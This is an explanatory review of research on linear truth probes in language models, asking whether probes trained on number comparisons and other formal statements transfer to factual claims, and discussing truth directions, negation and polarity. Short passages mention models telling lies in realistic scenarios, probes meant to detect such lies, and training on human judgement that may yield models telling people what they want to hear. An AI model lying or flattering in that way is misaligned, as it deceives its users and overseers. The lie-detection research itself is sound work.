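# Do truth probes trained on formal statements work on factual ones?

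## What truth probes are and why transfer from formal statements matters

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates, from the numbers inside a language model, whether a piece of text is true. To build one, researchers run many statements of known truth value through the model, record those numbers for each, and fit a rule that separates the true statements from the false, without changing the model. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced the technique on image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell applied it to the truth of statements in language models. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes could fail on something as simple as a negated sentence. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how well a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another.

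The disagreement matters most when a probe trained on formal statements is used on factual ones. Formal statements are claims in arithmetic, logic or mathematics, or about the behaviour of code, that can be settled by calculation or proof. Factual statements are claims about the world, and settling them requires evidence.

### From a sentence to a direction

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) includes both formal statements, such as "37 + 15 = 52," and factual ones, such as "The city of Paris is in France." A language model splits each sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers and punctuation marks, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which it updates using information from the tokens before it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of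 the models that Poulis and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

Researchers who study whole statements usually take the activation at the closing full stop. A token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so by the full stop the model has processed the entire claim. When Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the last word instead in *The Geometry of Truth*, the activations sometimes grouped by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

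The 4,096 numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by its own weight and adds the results to give a score. The weights define a direction in the same space, and the score measures how far along that direction a statement lies. If true statements lie towards one end and false statements towards the other, the direction is a truth direction. Finding such a direction does not show that the model uses it when writing.

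There are two standard ways to find such a direction. Logistic regression searches for weights that separate the training statements well. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation μ from each activation h and then fit

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until true statements receive high probabilities and false ones low, and the final w is the truth direction. The other method needs no search. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false statements, and subtracts:

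θ = μ_true − μ_false.

Marks and Tegmark favor this difference-of-means probe because, they argue, logistic regression can tilt away from the truth direction to avoid interference from another property. Suppose, as an invented example, that activations have only two numbers. True statements sit around (1, 0) and false ones around (−1, 0), and sentence length shifts both numbers by the same amount, anywhere from −3 to 3. The difference of means points along the truth axis, (1, 0), but it classifies badly because the shifts make the scores of true and false statements overlap. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels the shift and separates the training data perfectly. In a new domain where length shifts only the second number, the difference-of-means probe becomes perfect and the logistic probe makes mistakes, even though it was the better probe on the training data.

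Results on real data are less clear-cut. For the larger models they tested, Marks and Tegmark found logistic regression and difference of means about equally accurate on new datasets. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression did better when trained and tested on the same dataset, and accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

### Measuring transfer

Transfer is how well a probe trained on one domain works, without retraining, on another. In the basic experiment, researchers train a probe on arithmetic, for example, then freeze its weights and use it to score statements about cities. Repeating this for every pair of domains gives a grid, with each probe's result on new examples from its own domain along the diagonal. The diagonal is the baseline for judging the other scores, because a score that looks mediocre may be close to the best possible if even a probe trained on the target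 domain does little better. In a common variation called joint training, researchers train one probe on several domains at once and can then test it on a domain left out of training.

The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, −0.3 and −1.0. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it convenient for measuring transfer. Activations for sums and for cities may lie in different regions of the space, so a cut-off fitted to the sums could be useless for the cities even if the probe ranks the city statements correctly.

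An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. In some early layers, Poulis and colleagues' probe for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC close to 0 on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which means it separated true from false almost perfectly but ranked the false statements higher.

0.5 is not always the right baseline either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. When this classifier is trained on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y", it gets every item wrong, because the same pairs of numbers now have opposite labels. On that test, Marks and Tegmark's probes reached an accuracy of 0.07 for a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.55 for one with 70 billion. The 0.55 is far above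 the wording-only baseline of 0, even though it is close to what guessing would produce.

A probe's score on the dataset it was trained on is a poor guide to how well it transfers. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained several probes on one set of trivia questions. For one model, their difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of only 0.54 on validation questions from that set but 0.67 on a different set, where it beat every more elaborate probe. The labels may explain part of this result, since models often responded to the new questions by asking for clarification, which the automatic marking counted as an error.

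Researchers also compare the directions themselves. The cosine similarity of two directions a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The number needs care in both directions. In the two-number case above, the two probes have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 although they came from the same data. And in 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically land within about 0.02 of zero, so a similarity of 0.3 is low for two versions of the same thing and still far above chance. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, raise a further problem. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, fewer than 100 out of 8,192 dimensions in their data, while ordinary cosine similarity gives equal weight to the thousands along which almost nothing happens.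 They use a version weighted by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = (aᵀΣb) / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb)).

This amounts to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items, which is closer to what transfer depends on.

### Statement truth and answer correctness

In the examples so far, the model has processed a statement it did not generate. A probe that classifies such statements is a statement-truth probe. Marks and Tegmark study only this case, and under their definition "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value.

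An answer-correctness probe is a classifier trained to predict whether a model's response to a question is correct, using the model's activations for that response. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ask a model for the capital of Connecticut, let it respond freely, and label the response 1 if it matches the reference answer, "Hartford", and 0 if it doesn't. They then train the probe to predict this label. An arithmetic equivalent would be to ask for 37 + 15 and record whether the model answers 52. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) use the same method in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, but have another language model grade the responses.

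The two labels differ because "37 + 15 = 52" is true whichever model processes it, while the correctness of an answer depends on the model that gave it. A model is more often correct on questions that are easy for it, so an answer-correctness probe can do well just by detecting hard questions. Orgad and colleagues' results suggest how much this could contribute. On trivia questions with Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe at the end of the question, before the model had produced any of its answer, already reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 at the answer itself. Datasets of statements can be built to prevent this. Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false sentence for each city, so a probe can't use a city's obscurity to predict which sentence is true.

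A probe can also use an answer's length and phrasing to predict whether it is correct. Bhandari and colleagues address this by appending "True" or "False" to the model's answer and training the probe to predict whether the appended word fits. The word fits if it is "True" after a correct answer or "False" after a wrong one. All four combinations are equally common, so neither the answer alone nor the appended word alone predicts the label. These probes did worse than conventional answer-correctness probes on the original trivia set for two of three models, but better in five of six tests on other question sets. We would expect this pattern if conventional probes rely on cues specific to one dataset, but the labels may not explain all of the difference, because the two kinds of probe also use activations from different tokens.

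Much of the apparent conflict in the literature comes from comparing results about whether statements are true with results about whether a model's answers are correct. Orgad and colleagues present the poor transfer of their answer-correctness probes as a challenge to the universal truth encoding proposed by Marks and Tegmark, among others. Azizian and colleagues describe Marks and Tegmark's work as a study of correct and incorrect answers, although it explicitly excludes question answering. Poulis and colleagues keep the two lines of research separate. Both sets of findings would hold if a model had a single direction for the truth of what it processes and several unrelated signals that it has just made a mistake. The distinction does not resolve every dispute, because the failures on negated sentences occurred with statements.

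### Why start from formal statements

Formal labels are of interest because there are claims that people cannot check. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe aligning models whose behaviour humans cannot reliably supervise as a key problem. They warn that training on human judgement may produce models that tell people what they want to hear. A probe could help, but it must itself be trained on trustworthy labels.

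Computation can supply the truth labels for formal statements. A computer can check a sum far too long to do by hand, verify each step of a formal proof, or run a program and record what it does, without human misconceptions affecting the result. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) attributes much of the success of AI-written code to independent, deterministic checks of this kind, which many other domains lack. It is also easy to construct formal falsehoods that look like truths. Poulis and colleagues make their false sums by raising or lowering the correct result by 1 to 10. In the logic problems of *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a probe given only the proposed conclusion, without the premises, scores exactly 0.500.

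Most empirical claims have no such checker. Some, such as the location of Paris, are easy to look up and so make good test items. Probes are needed for claims such as whether a new compound will damage the liver, where evidence is slow, costly or disputed. The hope is to train a probe on statements that are easy to label and then rely on it for claims that are hard to label. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out a problem with such plans. Predictable generalisation would remove the need to evaluate the hard task, but validating the easy substitute takes some ability to evaluate the hard task. Experiments on probes get around this by using facts with known answers as stand-ins, which leaves open whether those facts resemble the hard claims.

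One use of formal labels is to train a probe from scratch. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) train a probe on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and apply it unchanged to other tasks, including detecting malicious computer commands. The probe's thousands of weights are all learned from number comparisons, so anything peculiar to those comparisons can affect them.

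Researchers can also use labels to choose among candidate features that a search without labels has already found. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known search of this kind. It takes pairs of contradictory statements and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair receive confident and opposite scores, without using any information about which one is true. Features other than truth also have this property, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) demonstrates that the search can find features other than knowledge, so someone has to choose among the candidates.

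Choosing among candidate probes takes very little information. Three yes-or-no facts are enough to single out one of eight candidates, and a fourth fixes which end of the direction means "true". Canavan and colleagues make a softer selection by combining 128 or 256 candidates and weighting each by its AUROC on the number comparisons. A candidate with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5. Selection requires less transfer than training does, because the formal labels are used only to identify the right candidate rather than train it. But selection cannot help if no candidate separates true statements from false ones, or if two candidates give the same answers on arithmetic but different answers on facts.

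### Four positions

Language models may track truth because doing so helps them predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trains a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. Separating true from false then helps the model predict what comes next, and a linear separation emerges during training. If large models acquire truth directions in the same way, how well those directions generalize should depend on how closely correct arithmetic correlates with correct geography in their training text.

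Researchers currently hold four positions on how general truth directions are. Marks and Tegmark introduced the view that sufficiently large models have one truth direction, which applies across topics and sentence forms. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, place truth in a shared subspace of a few dimensions (they find two), so a probe fitted to a narrow set of statements can pick out the wrong direction within it. Orgad and colleagues, and Azizian and colleagues, hold that models have separate correctness features for different skills or domains, and that these features have little in common. Ying and colleagues propose that some directions are domain-general and separate true from false in many domains, some are domain-specific and do so in only one, and others fall in between.

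## The case for one truth direction

The claim that large models represent truth along one direction, whatever the subject, begins with *The Geometry of Truth*. Marks and Tegmark released it in 2023 with experiments on two models of 13 billion parameters, and revised it in 2024 to compare Meta's LLaMA-2 models at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Much of the later work responds to it. Bürger and colleagues tested the claim on negated sentences, and Poulis and colleagues tested it on statements that take some computation. Azizian and colleagues tested it on models' own answers and found that the directions for different tasks were perpendicular. The original evidence is stronger than these replies might suggest, and part of it comes from probes trained only on comparisons between two numbers.

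### Statements chosen to be easy

Earlier researchers disagreed about truth probes partly because their data were messy. In an interview with the software company Arize AI, Marks recalled the statements "The earth avoids the sun" and "Footballs are spherical" from older datasets. Someone thinking of American football had apparently labelled the second false. When a probe fails on statements like these, the label may be wrong, or the model may not know the answer. Marks and Tegmark therefore wrote statements simple enough for a fairly small model to get right and threw out anything ambiguous. They also added three datasets from other researchers as harder tests.

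| Dataset | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons, "larger than" | "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" (true) | 1,980 |
| Number comparisons, "smaller than" | The same pairs of numbers, with "smaller" | 1,980 |
| City locations | "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" (false) | 1,496 |
| Spanish-English translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false) | 354 |
| Negated cities and negated translations | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" (true) | 1,496 and 354 |
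| Pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or" | "It is the case both that … and that …" | 1,500 of each |
| Companies (from other researchers) | "ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg" (true) | 1,200 |
| Common claims (from other researchers) | "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" (true) | 4,450 |
| Factual recall (from other researchers) | "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish" (true) | 31,960 |

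The number comparisons are the only purely formal statements in the collection. To make them, Marks and Tegmark spelled out the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, leaving out multiples of ten, and wrote a sentence for every ordered pair of different numbers. This gives 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements, half of them true. They avoided smaller numbers because LLaMA-13B represents the gap between one and ten as much larger than the gap between fifty and sixty, and that variation would have hidden everything else in their plots.

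A probe that detects only which number is bigger will classify the "larger than" set perfectly, so that set alone can't show whether a probe is detecting truth or size. Adding the "smaller than" set removes this shortcut, because each ordered pair of numbers then appears in one true sentence and one false one.

Comparisons of two numbers are easy as formal statements go, because the model does not have to work out and keep an intermediate result, as it would for a long sum. Good transfer from comparisons therefore does not guarantee good transfer from arithmetic in general.

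### From numbers to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the two comparison sets together and tested them on the 354 Spanish-English translations. Accuracy exceeded 95% in both LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. In the older LLaMA-13B, probes trained only on number comparisons reached at least 92% on the same test, whether they used logistic regression, the difference of means or the label-free search of Burns and colleagues.

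This result is hard to explain unless the two subjects share some feature, because number comparisons and translations differ in vocabulary, sentence form and the knowledge they draw on. Word association is a much less plausible explanation here than it is for transfer between cities and translations. A probe trained on either of those could detect that two words belong together, such as a city and its country or "jirafa" and "giraffe". But LLaMA-13B gives the false sentence "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" a higher probability than the true sentence "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four", so detecting which words tend to occur together would do little to help a probe trained on comparisons. The formal dataset is therefore the most informative one to train on, even though it is the narrowest.

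The 95% is easier to reach than it sounds because the test's false translations are random pairings, such as "silla" with "neighbor", that are wrong by a wide margin. Claims that people argue about are rarely so far off.

Before scoring a dataset, Marks and Tegmark subtract its average activation, then count every score above zero as "true". This requires no labels, but it does require a batch of statements from the new domain. Half the statements in the translation dataset are true, so the average also falls about midway between the true and the false ones, which is where a good cut-off should be. Someone checking a single claim about a new drug has no such batch, and if they collected one, they wouldn't know what share of it was true. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they find only a direction, and that many of their training sets did not determine the best cut-off. Their accuracies are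 therefore closer to a measure of how well the probe ranks true statements above false ones, like AUROC, than to the error rate of a finished lie detector.

Marks said in the interview that directions fitted to city locations alone could also classify number comparisons, translations and much more general statements with high accuracy. Good results on the datasets from other researchers made it unlikely that the effect was a quirk of data Marks had written. But probes trained on "larger than" did badly on "smaller than", and probes trained on cities did badly on negated statements about the same cities. These should have been among the easiest tests if truth has one direction.

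### Why opposite statements disagree

The failures also show up in plots of the activations. Marks and Tegmark used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. In each dataset they had written, true and false statements separated along the top few directions. After they removed those directions, a linear probe could find almost no difference between true and false statements in what remained. But the direction from false statements to true ones differed between some datasets. In LLaMA-13B, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were roughly opposite, and those for cities and negated cities were roughly perpendicular.

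*The Geometry of Truth* considers three explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only features such as number size that correlate with truth in particular datasets. It might have a separate truth direction for each type of statement, such as one for comparisons and another for negations. Or it might have one truth direction alongside other features that correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. The paper favors the third explanation, which it calls misalignment from correlational inconsistency.

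A small calculation shows how it would work. Suppose that after centering, the activation for a comparison is

h = t·a·u + g·b·v.

Here u is the truth direction and v is a second direction, perpendicular to it, that registers which number is bigger. Both have length 1. The label t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while g is +1 if the first number is bigger and −1 if it is smaller. The numbers a and b are the strengths of the two features. In the "larger than" set, g always equals t. In the "smaller than" set, g always equals −t. The differences of means are therefore

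θ_larger = 2(a·u + b·v) and θ_smaller = 2(a·u − b·v),

and the cosine similarity between them is

cos(θ_larger, θ_smaller) = (a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

Even with one truth direction, the similarity depends on the relative strength of truth and size. It is −0.8 if size is three times as strong as truth, 0 if they are equally strong, and 0.8 if truth is three times as strong as size. At −0.8, the two datasets appear to separate in opposite directions.

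The same calculation shows why training on statements with their opposites should help. In the pooled data, the size feature is positive for half the true statements and negative for the other half, so it cancels out of the average, leaving only the truth direction, 2a·u. On translations, where the size feature should not correlate with truth, the pooled probe avoids the noise that a probe trained only on "larger than" would pick up. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements and their opposites improved transfer overall.

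The angles between directions are weak evidence for this account, since a suitable choice of a and b can produce any angle, and separate truth directions for separate types of statement could produce the same ones. The pooled probe's success on a third subject is better evidence. If the truth direction for comparisons were unrelated to the one for translations, cancelling out number size would leave a direction that was useless for Spanish words. But in LLaMA-2-13B, the pooled probe exceeds 95% on translations, even though true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two comparison sets. The two sets must therefore share some component, even where they look opposed in a plot.

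Marks and Tegmark also point to how the directions change from layer to layer. In LLaMA-13B, the activations for cities and negated cities carry little information at layer 6. At layer 8, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two sets, and by layer 10 the directions are perpendicular. In the formula, the similarity rises from −1 to 0 as a grows from 0 to b. That would happen if the model computed the second feature first and truth a few layers later. Bürger and colleagues interpret the same kind of pattern differently, treating the second direction as a regular part of how models represent truth.

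### What changes with scale

The strongest argument for a single direction comes from comparing models of different sizes. The "larger than" and "smaller than" sets separate along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. The smallest model does worse than either. Its plots of the two sets looked normal separately, but in a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a replication posted on LessWrong by mishajw, Marks described the combined plot as degenerate. Marks added that truth probes generally seemed to transfer better in larger models.

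Marks and Tegmark suggest that models represent increasingly general properties as they grow. A small model represents surface features of the text, which can separate true from false statements in one narrow dataset but won't work on another. A mid-sized model may represent something more general, such as whether a sentence recalls a fact accurately or whether two names are closely associated. A direction for either property would work on statements about cities and translations but fail on statements about numbers. Only a large enough model would represent what true statements on different subjects have in common.

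The common direction in the 70-billion-parameter model is hard to find from one dataset. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that probes trained on that model with only "larger than" statements were right only about half the time on "smaller than" statements. From the calculation above, we would expect this if truth and size were about equally strong, because the difference of means for "larger than" would then lie at 45 degrees to the truth direction. A researcher who trains on one kind of comparison will therefore partly miss the common direction, even in a model that has one, and needs the opposite comparison to correct the error.

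If the trend with scale is real, it favors the one-direction view for current models, which are far more capable than any LLaMA-2 model. But the trend is based on three models from one family. Larger models also encode more facts and process text with fewer errors, which alone would make true and false statements easier to separate on every test set.

### Changing the model's verdict

To test whether the model uses the directions that probes find, Marks and Tegmark changed its activations and observed its output. The prompt listed several translation statements, each labeled TRUE or FALSE. The last statement, such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'", had no label, and the model had to predict the label.

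To find which activations affect the prediction, they first ran the model on this prompt and on a second version in which "one" replaces "floor", which makes the last statement true. They then swapped activations between the two runs, one at a time, and recorded how much each swap changed the prediction. Three groups of activations mattered, which were those for the changed word, those at the end of the statement, and those just before the output. In LLaMA-13B, the group at the end of the statement was in layers 7 to 13. Marks and Tegmark think the model stores whether the statement is true there.

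They then added a truth direction θ to those activations while the model processed a false statement. They scaled θ so that, by the probe's own score, it would carry the average false statement to the position of the average true one. Let PD be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The normalized indirect effect of the change is

NIE = (PD*⁻ − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻).

PD⁻ is the average for false statements left alone, PD⁺ is the average for true statements left alone, and PD*⁻ is the average for false statements after the change. Suppose, as an invented example, that true statements average 0.6 and false ones −0.6, and that adding θ raises the false ones to 0.3. The effect is then 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means that nothing happened. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does genuine truths. For the reverse test they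 subtract θ from true statements and compute

NIE = (PD*⁺ − PD⁺) / (PD⁻ − PD⁺).

Directions fitted to facts about cities had large effects on translations. In the 2023 experiments with LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction fitted to statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 when shifting false translations toward true, and 0.95 when shifting true ones toward false. Logistic regression on the same data gave 0.37 and 0.69. In LLaMA-13B, the best direction moved the average prediction for true translations from a 77% probability of TRUE to a 92% probability of FALSE. This effect of 1.41 means that the model favored FALSE more strongly for these translations than for ones that were actually wrong.

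The 2024 revision includes the test most relevant here, which takes a direction from number comparisons and uses it to change the model's verdict on translations of Spanish words. The result at 13 billion parameters is puzzling. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probe more accurate on translations, as the account of inconsistent features predicts, but made the direction less effective at changing the model's verdict on them. For statements about cities, adding the negated statements had made the direction more effective, raising the effects of the difference of means in LLaMA-2-13B from 0.77 to 0.85 and from 0.81 to 0.95.

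The earlier calculation suggests one possible reason. The difference of means is 2(a·u + b·v) for "larger than" and 2a·u for the pooled sets. Both move the activations equally far along the truth direction u, so pooling removes only the push along v. If the effect shrinks, v must have caused part of it, although by assumption v isn't truth. Features other than truth can move these verdicts, since directions fitted only to likely and unlikely text also did so. On this reading, some of the causal effect of the "larger than" direction is not evidence for a truth direction. The pooled direction would give the cleaner estimate, and in the 13-billion-parameter model its effect is the smaller of the two. The calculation is a simplification, though, because real activations have many more than two relevant features.

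### A wider replication on one model

The replication on LessWrong tested the claim on a much broader range of text. It used Llama-2-13b-chat, Meta's 13-billion-parameter chat model, and 18 datasets from three sources. Eight came from Burns and colleagues and ask, for example, whether a film review is positive or what a news article is about. Five came from *Representation Engineering*, which used multiple-choice questions. The other five were Marks and Tegmark's, with the "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons merged into one set. The author fitted probes in eight ways on each dataset at each of ten layers, which made 1,440 probes. Each was trained on 400 questions and tested on all 18 datasets.

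The author scored probes on other datasets by recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset, capped at 100%. Probes from the early layers did poorly. Among probes from layer 13 onwards, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy. The best, a difference-of-means probe at layer 21 trained on the topics of encyclopedia entries, recovered 92.8% on average.

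Recovered accuracy is a lenient measure. If the standard is 95%, a probe that is right 76% of the time recovers 80%, and guessing between two options recovers 53%. If the best probe on a hard dataset reached only 62.5%, guessing would recover 80%. A reader raised a version of this objection in the comments, and the author replied that the standards had looked sensible. However, the post gives only one of them, 99.3% for pairs of city statements joined by "and". For most datasets, the author also counted a probe as right whenever it scored the correct answer above an incorrect one, so the probes did not need a cut-off. The 36% does include weak methods and poor training sets, though, and someone who chose a probe carefully could expect to do better than the typical one.

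Transfer was also uneven in a way that a single direction does not predict. The author grouped the datasets by how well probes transferred between them and found three clusters, one for each source. The sources phrase their prompts differently, so probes could transfer better between two datasets on unrelated topics in the same format than between two on similar topics in different formats. Marks and Tegmark's datasets were the worst to train on, except for the pairs of city statements joined by "and", which were the best from any source. Neither Marks nor the author could explain why.

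Marks's comments on the post qualify the case at 13 billion parameters. Probes seemed to transfer better among datasets of recalled facts, such as cities and translations, than between those datasets and the number comparisons. Adding negated statements to the training data mostly helped with other negated statements and usually made transfer to ordinary ones slightly worse. A probe trained on cities alone did better on translations than one trained on cities and negated cities together. Close association could explain both observations. It correlates with truth in both cities and translations, so a probe that learned it would do better on both. Training on negations would remove that advantage. A probe trained on number comparisons would not learn this association, so it could transfer only through whatever truth signal number comparisons and recalled facts share.

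## The case for a shared subspace of a few dimensions

The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed on negated statements. If a language model represents truth along one direction, a probe should work equally well with or without the word "not". Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. A direction fitted to affirmative factual statements (those without "not") had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The probe ranked the negated statements almost entirely backwards, with false ones above true ones, and an explanation has to account for this reversal.

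### Truth and polarity

Bürger and colleagues explain the reversal with two directions that statements on different subjects share. In their model, the activation h for a statement is

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation, the label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G separates true statements from false ones whatever their polarity. The direction t_P also separates them, but true statements lie towards one end when affirmative and towards the other when negated.

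In a training set of affirmative statements, p is always +1 and the two terms merge into τ·(t_G + t_P). Nothing in the data can pull them apart. The difference of means is 2(t_G + t_P), so the probe scores statements along t_G + t_P. A negated statement differs from the average by τ·(t_G − t_P), and its score, leaving out the factor of 2, is

τ·(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = τ·(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

Whether the probe works on negated statements depends on whether t_G or t_P is longer. Suppose t_G has length 1. If t_P has length 0.5, true negated statements score 0.75 and false ones −0.75, so the probe works. If t_P also has length 1, every negated statement scores 0 and the probe does no better than chance. If t_P has length 2, true negated statements score −3 and false ones 3, so the probe ranks false statements above true ones. The probe works on affirmative statements in all three cases, so testing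 it on them would not reveal the problem.

Vicidomini's other measurements fit the third case. The directions for affirmative and negated facts had a cosine similarity of −0.415, which means t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G if the two are perpendicular. Replacing the affirmative direction with t_G, calculated from both kinds of statement, raised the AUROC on negated facts from 0.079 to 0.954. Vicidomini also mixed affirmative and negated pairs, without marking which were which, and looked for the direction along which the true and false members of a pair differed most. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G, as expected if t_P is longer.

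The algebra is the same as in Marks and Tegmark's account of number comparisons, with t_P in place of number size. The product τ·p also has a similar meaning. It represents whether the sentence would be true without any "not", or roughly, whether the city and the country belong together. It is +1 for "Paris is in France" and for the false statement "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both statements about Paris and Australia. We can't tell from the formula alone whether this is a separate feature, as Marks and Tegmark would argue, or part of how models represent truth, because both descriptions give the same activations. Bürger and colleagues report the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

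### A detector built on the model

Bürger and colleagues turned the idea into a probe called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) describe the procedure in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Training subtracts the average activation and uses least squares to find a truth direction from both affirmative and negated statements. Logistic regression then finds a second direction, which separates affirmative statements from negated ones whether or not they are true. (This direction represents polarity itself, so it is not t_P.) The probe scores each statement along both directions and combines the two scores into a probability.

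The finished detector is still an ordinary linear probe, because a weighted sum of scores along two directions is a score along one combined direction. The polarity score lets the detector use different cut-offs for affirmative and negated statements, but can't change which end of the truth direction means "true". The two-dimensional view is therefore compatible with a single direction that works for both polarities, but it rules out relying on affirmative statements alone to find that direction.

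Bürger and colleagues trained and tested their probe on datasets that each cover one topic, such as city locations or Spanish-English translations, along with negated versions. They tested it on topics and statement types that were not in its training data, and on lies that a model told in 52 realistic scenarios. For LLaMA3-8B, the first author sorted the model's replies into lies and honest answers by hand. The published abstract reports 94% accuracy on both factual statements and the realistic lies. The abstract on the conference website reports 95% for simple lies and 82% for realistic ones, while the conference slides report 93.8% ± 1.5 points for the realistic ones. None of these figures covers arithmetic, mathematics or code.

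The closest thing to a test on formal statements is in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025). They trained TTPD and other probes on affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on 14 new datasets, which included statements joined by "and" or "or" as well as more varied facts. In Gemma-2-9B, TTPD's accuracy was steady from layer 21 onwards, while that of plain logistic regression fluctuated. The truth of a joined statement follows logically from the truth of its parts, but the parts here were still factual claims about the world.

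Polarity is also only one of the properties that can be confused with truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-authored, found that each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of three tests where truth ran opposite to another property, such as how likely the model was to produce the answer.

### Does the second direction last?

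The main criticism of the two-dimensional view is that Bürger and colleagues analyzed a single layer, which for LLaMA3-8B was layer 12 of 32. Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured how much of the truth-related variance (the variation in activations that goes with the true and false labels) lay along each direction.

| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G |
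|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| Middle layers and later | declining | larger than t_P |

These shares match the behavior of the probes. If each share is proportional to the square of the direction's length, t_P is about twice as long as t_G at layer 7, and the formula predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements will rank false negated statements above true ones. Poulis and colleagues saw this from layer 4 to layer 10. At layer 12, where the two directions are equally strong, the formula predicts that the probe will do no better than chance on negated statements. In the middle layers, where t_G is stronger, the probe trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones.

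Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. On this reading, the model first computes whether the city and country match, then applies the "not", and this second step is only partly complete at layer 12. Bürger and colleagues' selection method may have made them more likely to choose a layer in the middle of this transition. They looked for a large gap between true and false statements relative to the spread within each group. In a dataset with only one polarity, separation along t_P widens that gap as much as separation along t_G does, so the criterion does not favor a later layer where t_P has faded.

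This criticism doesn't undermine the explanation of the negation failure, and the layer-by-layer results even support it. The claim that truth generally needs two dimensions is less well supported. Even at layer 12, two is not exact, since t_G and t_P together cover only about two thirds of the truth-related variance if they don't overlap.

More capable models may also rely less on t_P. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the direction for affirmative statements and the general direction were more similar in models with greater general ability. In the formula, this happens when t_P shrinks relative to t_G. They left TTPD out of their main experiments for this reason, and because its outputs on a set of yes-or-no questions closely resembled those of a simple difference-of-means probe. Vicidomini's results fit this trend, since t_P was still the stronger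 direction about halfway through the layers of a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. But the models compared differ in family as well as ability, and Poulis and colleagues tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

### Training on more than forty datasets

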